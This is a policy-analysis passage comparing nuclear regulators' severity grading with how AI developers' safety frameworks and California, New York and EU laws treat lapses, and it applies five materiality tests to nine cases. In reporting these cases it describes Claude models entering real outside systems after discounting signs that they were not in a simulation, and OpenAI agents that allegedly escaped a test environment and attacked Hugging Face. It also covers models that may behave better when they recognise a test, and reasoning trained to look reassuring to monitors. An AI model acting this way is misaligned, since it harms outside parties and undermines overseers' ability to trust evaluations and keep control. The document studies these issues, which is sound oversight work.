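### The NRC's 25-year trends

To justify fewer inspections, the NRC's staff compiled trends since the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000. King reported these declines:

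| Measure | Decline | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Findings above green, per year | About 70 percent | Since 2015, against 2000 to 2014 |
| Performance indicators worse than green, per year | 86 percent | 2015 to 2024, against 2000 to 2014 |
| Accident precursors (events or faults that made core damage more likely), per year | About 60 percent | Over 25 years |
| Scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns), per year | About half | Since 2020, against the first five years |

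Scram counts are the most trustworthy of these figures, since a reactor either shut down or did not. Together, the figures are good evidence that American reactors have become safer, but much weaker evidence that people at the plants break fewer rules.

The fall in findings above green has at least two other causes. Part of it came from the NRC changing some of its thresholds for security findings. King attributed much of the rest to modifications that left plants less vulnerable when equipment fails. If a plant adds a third emergency pump, a mechanic who disables one of the others adds less risk than before, so a lapse that would have been white may now be green even though the mechanic is no more careful.

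Inspection hours also fell. King compared the 2,165 hours a year that the NRC planned for each site in 2000 with 2,012 hours at the time of the staff's review, which makes the effort look almost constant. Crowell fairly called this somewhat misleading, because the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. But the drop from that peak is only 16 percent, which can't explain most of a 70 percent fall in findings unless the lost hours would have produced unusually many of them.

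Green findings are a poorer guide, as King acknowledged. The number revealed by visible problems at plants fell by between a quarter and a half over about 20 years. The number that inspectors had to find themselves fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose more sharply until 2024. In those years the NRC retrained its inspectors and rewrote its examples of minor lapses, and the pandemic disrupted inspections. The larger swings probably reflect changes in inspection more than changes in the plants.

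#### Twelve white findings in 972

King counted 972 findings under the procedure on how companies fix their own problems. Twelve were white, and none of those came from the team inspection held every two years. The staff used this to argue for ending the team inspection.

The argument is statistically weak. If, for example, the team made 100 of the 972 findings, and these were as likely to be white as the others, there would be about a 27 percent chance that it made none of the 12 white findings. Crowell's more basic objection was that the count misrepresents the team's purpose. Its job was to check whether a company's own system for catching problems works, and where it does, lapses get fixed before they can become white findings.

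The count also can't establish whether green findings are early warnings, because it doesn't show whether the plants with white findings had more green ones beforehand.

### Do small lapses predict large ones?

Many people in the nuclear field believe that minor problems predict major ones. CBS News quoted David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, as saying that tolerating minor problems sets the stage for major ones. The NRC relies on a similar idea when it looks for shared causes behind findings. According to GAO, the agency presumed when it designed its oversight that such causes would help it identify plants with significant problems.

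GAO's figures give some reason to doubt that this worked well. At the time, a plant generally qualified for a formal warning about a shared cause if it had four findings with the same cause within a year and the NRC was concerned about its progress. Between 2001 and 2012, the NRC gave at least one such warning to 15 of the 16 plants in the Midwest, but to only 7 of the 18 in the Southeast. A warning that nearly every plant in a region receives at some point does little to identify the bad ones. The West had by far the most low-grade findings per reactor, yet it had about as many escalated findings per reactor as the Northeast. The West's strict inspectors may have caught problems before they grew, or the low-grade findings may have had little to do with the serious ones.

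Four regions are too few to show whether small lapses predict serious ones. A proper test would compare each plant's small lapses in one year with its serious lapses in later years, allowing for how strict the inspectors were. The NRC's trend figures can't be used for this because they are totals for all plants. Outsiders would also have had trouble running the test with the records GAO examined, since 95 percent of the findings had no case number linking them to related documents.

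Even a real warning sign would produce many false alarms, because serious failures are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 plants are heading for a serious failure, and that clusters of small lapses appear at 4 of those 5 and at 19 of the other 95. A plant with a cluster is then more than three times as likely to be heading for failure as the average plant, but 19 of the 23 plants with clusters are fine. If stricter inspectors found clusters at all 5 plants heading for failure but also at 45 of the others, only one in ten plants with clusters would be heading for failure. A one-in-ten chance might justify a closer look at each of these plants, but not a fine.

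#### What a low grade can tell a regulator

A single low grade for a procedural lapse therefore has almost no predictive value. If a plant tests its generator three days late, a green finding may accurately describe the consequences, but it gives almost no reason to expect a failure next year. Comparing totals between plants is also not very informative if different offices inspected them.

Low grades are more useful when the inspectors and the threshold have stayed the same and the lapses have something in common. If a repair shop had two late calibrations last year and has ten this year, all because nobody has replaced the clerk who kept the schedule, the trend points to a problem that will continue until somebody fixes it.

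Late tests and missing records are also easier to measure consistently than most other lapses, because inspectors can count them without grading them. Two inspectors may disagree about whether a late calibration matters, but they should agree that it was due on Monday and happened on Thursday. A regulator that counted overdue tests separately from the grades would have a measure that depends much less on the inspector.

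Many small lapses no longer qualify as NRC findings, so more of this information now stays in the companies' own records. Crowell, who voted for the higher threshold, wanted the agency to review those records as well as the published findings when it checks whether inspectors apply the threshold consistently. They could also show whether plants with many lapses now classed as minor later have more serious ones.

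## What AI safety frameworks and AI laws say about the gravity of a lapse

AI developers, like reactor operators, keep most of the records of their own small lapses. But no AI regulator routinely inspects those records and grades the lapses on a published severity scale. The closest substitutes for such a scale are a few phrases in the developers' frameworks and in the laws of California, New York and the European Union.

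Most frameworks have a scale of seriousness that ranks models rather than breaches. OpenAI distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capability, and the framework Meta published in February 2025 sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. These levels determine which safeguards a model needs, but they don't help anyone judge how serious a breach is, such as a developer testing the model three days late.

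### What the developers promise

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed provisions on noncompliance. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on December 2.

Some of the policy's commitments are specific enough that a breach would be identifiable. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months and share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. About once a year, it must also hire an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Other parts are deliberately not binding. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one is not a breach, but the next Risk Report must mention it.

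Anthropic's promise about safeguards falls in between. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep to that description or to track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations." A week-long failure of a safeguard therefore does not breach this promise if Anthropic tracks and reports it. The company should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

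Anthropic employees can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic investigates, takes "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms the breach, and documents what it found. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, confirmed or not.

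The policy sets one threshold for seriousness. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves "a material safety risk," it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. The policy does not define "material," and Anthropic decides whether a breach qualifies.

Suppose an employee reports that a colleague backdated the record of a weapons test that the model passed. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that there was no material safety risk because the model was safe, or that there was one because the colleague's other records are now in doubt. If it found no material risk, the board might not hear about the false record until the next quarterly update. Either way, the public might never hear about it.

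The yearly outside review partly makes up for this, since the reviewer doesn't have to wait for an employee to complain. It covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," so it is well suited to finding late tests and missing approvals. But the policy doesn't require the result to be published or include a scale for ranking the findings.

#### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Any employee can raise concerns about a possible violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct confirmed violations in proportion. "In proportion" implies that some violations are worse than others, but the framework does not explain how to tell which are worse.

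Under the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, internal governance bodies approve the response when a model nears a dangerous capability. Google also aims to inform governments if such a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. "Material" describes the danger from the model, so a developer could break every procedure in the framework without reaching that threshold. Meta's 2025 framework likewise describes how senior staff decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't say how to grade a failure to follow that process.

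#### Voluntary and legal frameworks

Some developers now have two safety documents, and only one may be legally enforceable. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's new law, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 for the California law and the EU's rules. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which it said included internal practices beyond what the law requires.

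A developer has a good reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from its framework under the law. If every ambitious promise could lead to a fine, the company would make fewer of them, as a reactor operator might. But a lapse under the voluntary policy, the better known of the two, may then have no legal consequence. A developer might argue that a late test broke only its voluntary policy. The state could answer that this policy also describes how the company manages catastrophic risk and therefore counts as its framework under the law. No court seems to have settled the question.

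### When a lapse breaks the law

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which train the models that require the most computing power and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

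According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a large developer faces a civil penalty in four situations:

- It fails to publish or send a required document.
- It makes a prohibited false statement.
- It fails to report an incident that the law covers.
- It fails to comply with its own framework.

The last item turns a company's own rule into a legal duty. It has no materiality test, so a weapons-capability test run three days after the framework's deadline is a violation even if the model passes. Under the law, the gravity of a lapse matters only to the penalty, which is based on "the severity of the violation" and can't exceed $1 million. In practice, the Attorney General, who enforces the law, can decline to sue over a trivial lapse.

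The clause does not define severity. A court could consider the danger, the developer's intent, the length of the delay or the harm to the state's oversight, but the clause does not rank these factors. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on the severity and duration of the noncompliance. But the clause mentions only severity, so duration would have to count as part of severity or increase the number of violations. The clause does not specify whether ten days of noncompliance are one violation or ten. The NRC can fine a company for each day of a violation, so its legal maximum for three days is about $1.1 million, slightly more than California's limit for a single violation of any length.

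SB 53 includes materiality in its rule on false statements. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes the ban on "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban also covers statements about how a large developer is carrying out its framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the legislature added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Such an exception might have protected Virginia Electric, which had believed its false statements.

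So a developer that honestly misdescribes its safeguards has a defense, but one that honestly forgets a test does not. This seems backwards as a way to punish fault, but it makes more sense as a way to let companies speak freely about uncertain risks while holding them to promises they chose to make.

#### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

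The amended act allows penalties on the same four grounds as California's, including failure to follow one's own framework, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the amount "determined based on the severity of the violation." The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

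New York therefore counts repetition separately from severity, but crudely. Unlike the NRC's test for repetition, the clause does not require the violations to be connected, so the higher limit could apply to a developer that publishes one document late and, years later, misses an unrelated test. The legislature's statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little more helpful. It refers to developers taking due care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks, which suggests that a lapse matters more for a more dangerous model.

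New York bases one penalty on the number of days a violation lasts, so the developer and the state can calculate it without judging severity. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file it or to correct false information. A statement filed three days late would cost $3,000, a trivial amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

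Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

#### The European Union

A lapse under a developer's framework breaches the EU AI Act of 2024 only if it also violates a duty in the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer can sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use its compliance with the code to show that it meets these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. If a signatory tested a model three days later than its framework requires, the European Commission would still have to connect the delay to one of the Act's duties to treat it as a breach.

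Signatories to the code must assess at least once a year how well they have followed their frameworks, listing any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their adherence. The code also has a graded scale, but it grades harm rather than lapses. A developer has two days to send a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for certain other serious harms.

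Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests, even if the error is not material. In setting the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account any commitments the developer made under a code of practice.

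These criteria are more informative than the American ones, because they separate how long a breach lasted from how bad it was, and because any fine requires fault. But neither "gravity" nor "severity" is defined. The difference in fines is much clearer, since a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Does a framework lapse break the law by itself? | Maximum penalty | What determines the amount |
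|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | Yes | $1 million per violation | Severity |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Yes | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Severity, with a higher limit after the first violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines for these developers from August 2, 2026 | No | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nature, gravity and duration, plus proportionality and code commitments |

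#### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a developer under these rules yet, so nobody knows how a regulator or court would grade a late test.

In August, the California Department of Justice opened a formal investigation into an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of September, it announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta also said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

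SB 53 may not be the law that matters most in that investigation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, considered the narrower scope a mistake. The hack was probably excluded because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in to another company's computers normally causes neither. A developer can therefore owe a penalty for a harmless late test but have no duty under the same law to report a model that entered somebody else's systems.

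The state may also have trouble finding lapses. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, argued that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more favorable, describing the law as a first step that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while letting the government check their claims, but it agrees that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation. It also notes that California has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail affects grading because a developer can hardly breach a framework that promises only to test models "regularly."

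### Five lapses and alleged lapses

#### Anthropic's late evaluations, 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy and reviewed how well it had followed it. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings on its policy page:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the end of the required three-month interval.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of how well a model works on its own, although the policy could be read as requiring a policy update first.
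- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform at its best.
- Evaluations in one area were not designed to show that a model would stay below a danger threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic found that all four "posed minimal risk to the safety of our models." It said the three-day delay had produced better evaluations, that its new tasks were a stronger test, and that the risk of having seriously underestimated a model was low. It also disclosed the missing techniques in its internal report on the model's capabilities.

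The missing techniques could matter more than the delay. One of them, best-of-N, gives the model several attempts at a task and keeps the best. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will probably fail a single attempt, but it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An evaluation that omits best-of-N can therefore wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task, even if the evaluation finishes on time.

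Anthropic clearly missed the evaluation interval as it understood it, although it called the definition ambiguous. Whether changing the tasks was a breach depends on how the old policy is read. The company's corrections are unusual by other industries' standards. It started tracking gaps in elicitation, but it responded to the late evaluations by clarifying the interval and extending it to six months. The longer interval may have been sensible, since Anthropic believed that the shorter one led to rushed work, but a reactor operator that tests its generator late can't double the test interval without satisfying its regulator.

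The disclosure itself was voluntary, and SB 53 did not yet exist. Without it, outsiders would probably never have known about the three days.

#### Google's late model card, 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish its model card, which describes the model's testing and limits, until about three weeks later. Critics said the delay broke promises Google had made to governments. In 2023 it had told the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and in 2024 it had signed commitments in Seoul to be open about how it manages serious risks.

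Google replied that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It later said it was meeting its public commitments.

Google did not clearly break any commitment in its own safety framework, because the framework set no deadline for a model card. The case that it broke its wider promises is stronger, but depends on whether an experimental release to the public counts as a release. The experimental label did not make the model less available to its users.

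A similar delay could now break the law in California. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The word "experimental" might still matter, because sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment under the law. That exception would be hard to apply to a model offered to the general public for everyday use.

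#### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

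OpenAI told Fortune that it believed it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

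A breach is possible but not clear, because the two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what the rule means. If a company can settle every ambiguity in its own favor after releasing a model, its framework does little to restrain it, even though a developer usually knows best what it meant by the text. The fairest test would be how an informed outsider would have read the text on the day of the release. An internal memo from before the release that used OpenAI's narrower reading would also be much better evidence than an explanation written after the complaint.

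#### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered dangers including the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research. In November METR, an independent evaluator with access to the company's internal data, concluded that the report had understated how much progress was accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research.

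The estimate is close to a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Progress compounds, so if models normally advance by a factor of 9 in a year, double the rate means a factor of 81. On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

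METR's criticism does not show that Anthropic broke its policy. The policy calls for reports that are "direct, candid, and informative," and a candid report can still contain a poor estimate. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. A critic would need evidence that the company ignored its own data or wrote something it did not believe to show a breach. An honest and reasonable underestimate would also fall within the good-faith exception in California law.

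The error could still have affected oversight. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report whose public version leaves out important information. That requirement does not apply if the report places the model below the threshold. The yearly procedural review would not necessarily catch such an error.

#### Claude models in real outside systems, 2026

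Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

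This was more than a procedural lapse, because a safeguard failed and outsiders' systems were affected. Yet a broken framework commitment is harder to identify here than with the evaluations that were three days late. Anthropic's August report lists isolated test environments among its safeguards, but the policy lets the company depart from a safeguard it has described if it tracks and reports the deviation. The company did disclose the incidents. Showing a clear breach would require a more specific promise, such as one to check every test environment's connections before a test began, and evidence that staff had not done so.

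## Which materiality tests could grade AI framework lapses

The nuclear, aviation and drug regulators use at least five different tests to decide how much a lapse matters. Reworded for AI developers, they are:

- **Actual harm:** did the lapse injure anyone, do damage, or let a model do something it should not have done? Actual consequences are one of the four factors the NRC weighs when it chooses a severity level.
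- **Added risk:** how much more likely did the lapse make a serious accident? The NRC ranks most reactor findings this way.
- **Changed decision:** could doing the step properly have changed a decision about releasing or safeguarding a model? The NRC asks much the same about skipped maintenance risk assessments, and about information its own officials should have had.
- **Influence on overseers:** could the lapse have misled a regulator, a board or a public reader? This comes from the NRC's rules on false and missing reports.
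- **Lost proof:** was the skipped step the main evidence that the model was safe? Drug regulators give an unvalidated sterilizer the worst grade for this reason.

AI sources include parts of this scheme but not all of it. The EU's code sets reporting deadlines by actual harm, Anthropic's phrase "a material safety risk" is a loose version of the added-risk test, and California's ban on materially false statements protects overseers from being misled. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) comes closest to the changed-decision test. It suggests that a company could delay releases until it complies with its framework in "key areas," such as the process for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold. But the paper uses these areas to decide whether to hold back a release, not to grade a lapse. Using all five tests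 to grade AI lapses is therefore an extrapolation from other industries.

Fault needs its own scale, as it has at the FAA. Suppose two developers each run a weapons test three days late, one because its engineers were fixing a bug in the test, the other because a manager wanted to announce the model before anyone saw the results. The delay has the same effects, so the two lapses get the same grade on all five materiality tests and differ only on a scale for fault. Falsification is partly covered by the materiality tests, because it also damages the proof of safety.

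### Actual harm

The harm test is the easiest of the five to explain to the public, and a grader can apply it without a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe. But almost every procedural lapse scores zero on it, including skipping a test for weapons capabilities on a dangerous model that nobody has misused yet.

Harm from AI can also be hard to notice or trace. Instruments around a reactor detect a release of radiation, but no instrument detects that somebody has learned from a model how to grow a virus and will use that knowledge next year. A developer can fail to notice even a large cyberattack. California has sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. Because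 a lack of known harm is weaker evidence that no harm occurred for a model than for a reactor, a sensible rule would raise a lapse's grade if harm was found but would not lower it if none was.

### Added risk

Frontier safety frameworks exist to keep the risk of catastrophe low, so it makes sense to grade a lapse by how much risk it added. This would also let a regulator ignore a breach that could not have mattered. But the NRC's version of this test needs a model of accident frequencies.

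Nobody has such a model for AI, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is a first attempt. Assessors start from a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use. For each aspect, they trace the steps by which it could harm society. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each outcome in broad bands, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the system.

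The method is useful for grading lapses because assessors record what each estimate depends on. If a developer discovers that it skipped an evaluation, it can look up which estimates relied on that evaluation.

However, AI lacks three things that nuclear analysts take for granted. There is little history of failures from which to calculate rates. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with separate failure rates, as they can a power station. And the network's behavior can change after further training or in a new setting. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

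The bands are also too wide to measure most lapses. Suppose assessors believe an untested model adds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 a year to the chance of a catastrophe. A test that is three days late exposes the public to that extra risk for 3/365 of a year, which adds between about 0.08 and 82 in a million. On the NRC's scale for core damage, the delay could rate anywhere from green to yellow.

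Developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks' contents, gave one of them zero on whether it showed that its safeguards would keep risk below its stated tolerance.

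Added risk can still help compare similar lapses. A 30-day delay creates about ten times as much exposure as a three-day delay, whatever the underlying frequency, and a lapse involving a model with millions of users probably matters more than one involving a prototype that ten employees can reach. For comparisons between different kinds of lapse, the evidence may not support anything more precise than the FAA's verbal scale of remote, possible and likely harm.

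### Changed decision

A framework is mostly a set of assessments that are supposed to lead to decisions. For example, a company may release a model if it passes a test, but must first tighten security if it fails. Asking whether a missed assessment could have changed the decision therefore fits the framework's purpose. It also requires much less information than estimating accident frequencies, because the framework often specifies which result triggers which safeguard.

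The test is prone to hindsight bias, though. If a model passes a late evaluation, the delay looks harmless because testing on time would have changed nothing, but the same delay looks reckless if the model fails.

The developer is also the main source of evidence about its own decisions. A company that ignores bad results could truthfully say that it would have released the model anyway, and so receive the lowest severity grade for skipping the test. The grader should therefore ask what the framework would have required after a bad result, not what the company would have done.

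Graders can limit hindsight more easily if they use only what people knew on the day the test was due. Suppose a framework requires tighter security once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If the previous version completed 5 percent and the new one is a small update, the overdue test was unlikely to change the security decision. If the previous version completed 45 percent, the test could easily have changed it, and the lapse is more serious even if the new model turns out to complete only 48 percent.

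This is stricter than the NRC's method for maintenance assessments, which relies on what a correct assessment would have found. An AI developer can't always establish that afterwards. It can sometimes run a skipped test later on the same model, but better testing methods may then give a different result from the one it would have got at the time.

### Influence on overseers

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's dangers from the company that built it. Homewood and colleagues point out that the same is true of many insiders, including board members, senior managers and employees on other projects. A missing or misleading document can distort both groups' decisions, even if the model is harmless.

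The NRC's version of this test assumes that someone with the power to act relies on the document. But no official has to approve an ordinary model release in California, and few people may read all of a 186-page risk report. If nobody would have acted on the missing information, it is hard to say what difference the omission made.

Some people do rely on these documents. Homewood and colleagues note that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so one company's inaccurate report could lead another to loosen its safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, argues that people relied on the company's earlier commitments and that abandoning them, even openly, made later trust and coordination harder.

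A grader should have to name a reader and a decision that the lapse could have influenced. Otherwise, every typing error in a public document could count as influence. Acceptable answers would include "the board approved the release after reading this summary" and "the Attorney General would have asked for the test results." The grader need not show that the reader was fooled, since US courts ask only whether a false statement had a natural tendency to influence the decision.

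### Lost proof

A model, like a vial of injectable medicine, can look fine and still be dangerous. A week of ordinary use without an incident is little evidence of whether the model would help a determined terrorist. The steps meant to reveal such dangers are therefore more important, just as validating the sterilizer is for injectable medicine.

An AI developer can also lose proof by damaging evidence it already had. Many safety methods depend on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training rewards the model for how that reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reassuring reasoning, and its monitors will learn less from it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz lists exposing reasoning to such rewards among several mistakes the company disclosed. That mistake may have done no harm and changed no release decision,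 but it could make later evidence about the model less trustworthy.

A grader of AI lapses should ask what evidence remains after a skipped step, because this test might otherwise make every skipped step grave. Skipping the only biology test, for example, loses much more evidence than skipping one of six that overlap. Drug inspectors make a similar allowance. Under PIC/S's *Guidance on Classification of GMP Deficiencies* (2019), a plant without an area for sampling raw materials normally has a major deficiency, but inspectors can put it in the lower class "other" if the plant takes adequate precautions. American law, by contrast, calls a drug adulterated for any breach of manufacturing practice.

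A harder problem is that AI evaluations are weaker evidence than a validated process. A drug maker proves that a sterilizing cycle works and then repeats it, so the proof also applies to each later batch. Each new model is more like a new process than a new batch. It may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

In April 2026, Anthropic argued that its assessment of its Mythos Preview model would probably have detected coherent misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues goals its developers do not want. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how reliable that argument was and suggested that current assessments are not critical, because models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, skipping the assessment would not have removed the main reason for thinking the model safe.

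Taken alone, this has the perverse result that the worse a developer's tests are, the less skipping them counts against it. A grader could avoid this by holding developers to their own safety arguments. If a company named an evaluation as its main reason for releasing a model, it couldn't later argue that the evaluation would have proved little.

### The tests applied to nine cases

Two of the nine cases below are alleged reporting failures from 2026, and a third involves the attack on Hugging Face.

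On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave more than 40 organizations access so they could look for security flaws in important software. Its policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and it published one that day. However, its launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already been using the model for several weeks. The policy did not define public deployment, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that no principled definition would include the 40 organizations and leave out the partners.

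In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project, the watchdog that complained, says that framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

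California alleges much more than a reporting failure in its complaint about the Hugging Face attack. It says hundreds of AI agents attacked the company for about two and a half days after leaving a flawed test environment. It also says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were getting out, while assuring the public that it kept such sessions under strict control. The state sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws.

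The table takes the critics' facts as true where a lapse is only alleged.

| Lapse | Actual harm | Added risk | Changed decision | Influence on overseers | Lost proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations, three days late (2024) | None known | Very small | Unlikely | Little | No, only delayed |
| Anthropic's missing elicitation techniques (2024) | None known | Unknown | Possible | Some | Partly |
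| Google's late model card (2025) | None known | Very small, if Google had tested the model | Unlikely | Yes | Only for outsiders |
| OpenAI's missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (alleged, 2026) | None known | Unknown | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Anthropic's late discussion of Mythos Preview (alleged, 2026) | None known | Probably small | Unlikely | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers (alleged, 2026) | None known | Unknown | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it never assessed loss of control |
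| Anthropic's low estimate of AI's effect on research speed (alleged, 2026) | None known | Unknown | Possible | Yes | No |
| Claude models in real outside systems (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Little, after a later review |
| OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face (alleged, 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's three-day delay is minor on every test, and the Hugging Face attack is serious on every test if California is right, so a regulator's choice of test hardly matters for these two cases. The choice matters most for OpenAI's missing risk tiers and for the Claude models that entered outside systems. The tests give conflicting results in both cases, and the pattern of results in one is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the other.

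#### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Leaving a rating out of a document doesn't change how a model behaves. The missing tier probably didn't change any decisions about cyberattacks either, because OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating in its other framework. A regulator who looked only at harm and at decisions about safeguards against hacking could call the omission a formality.

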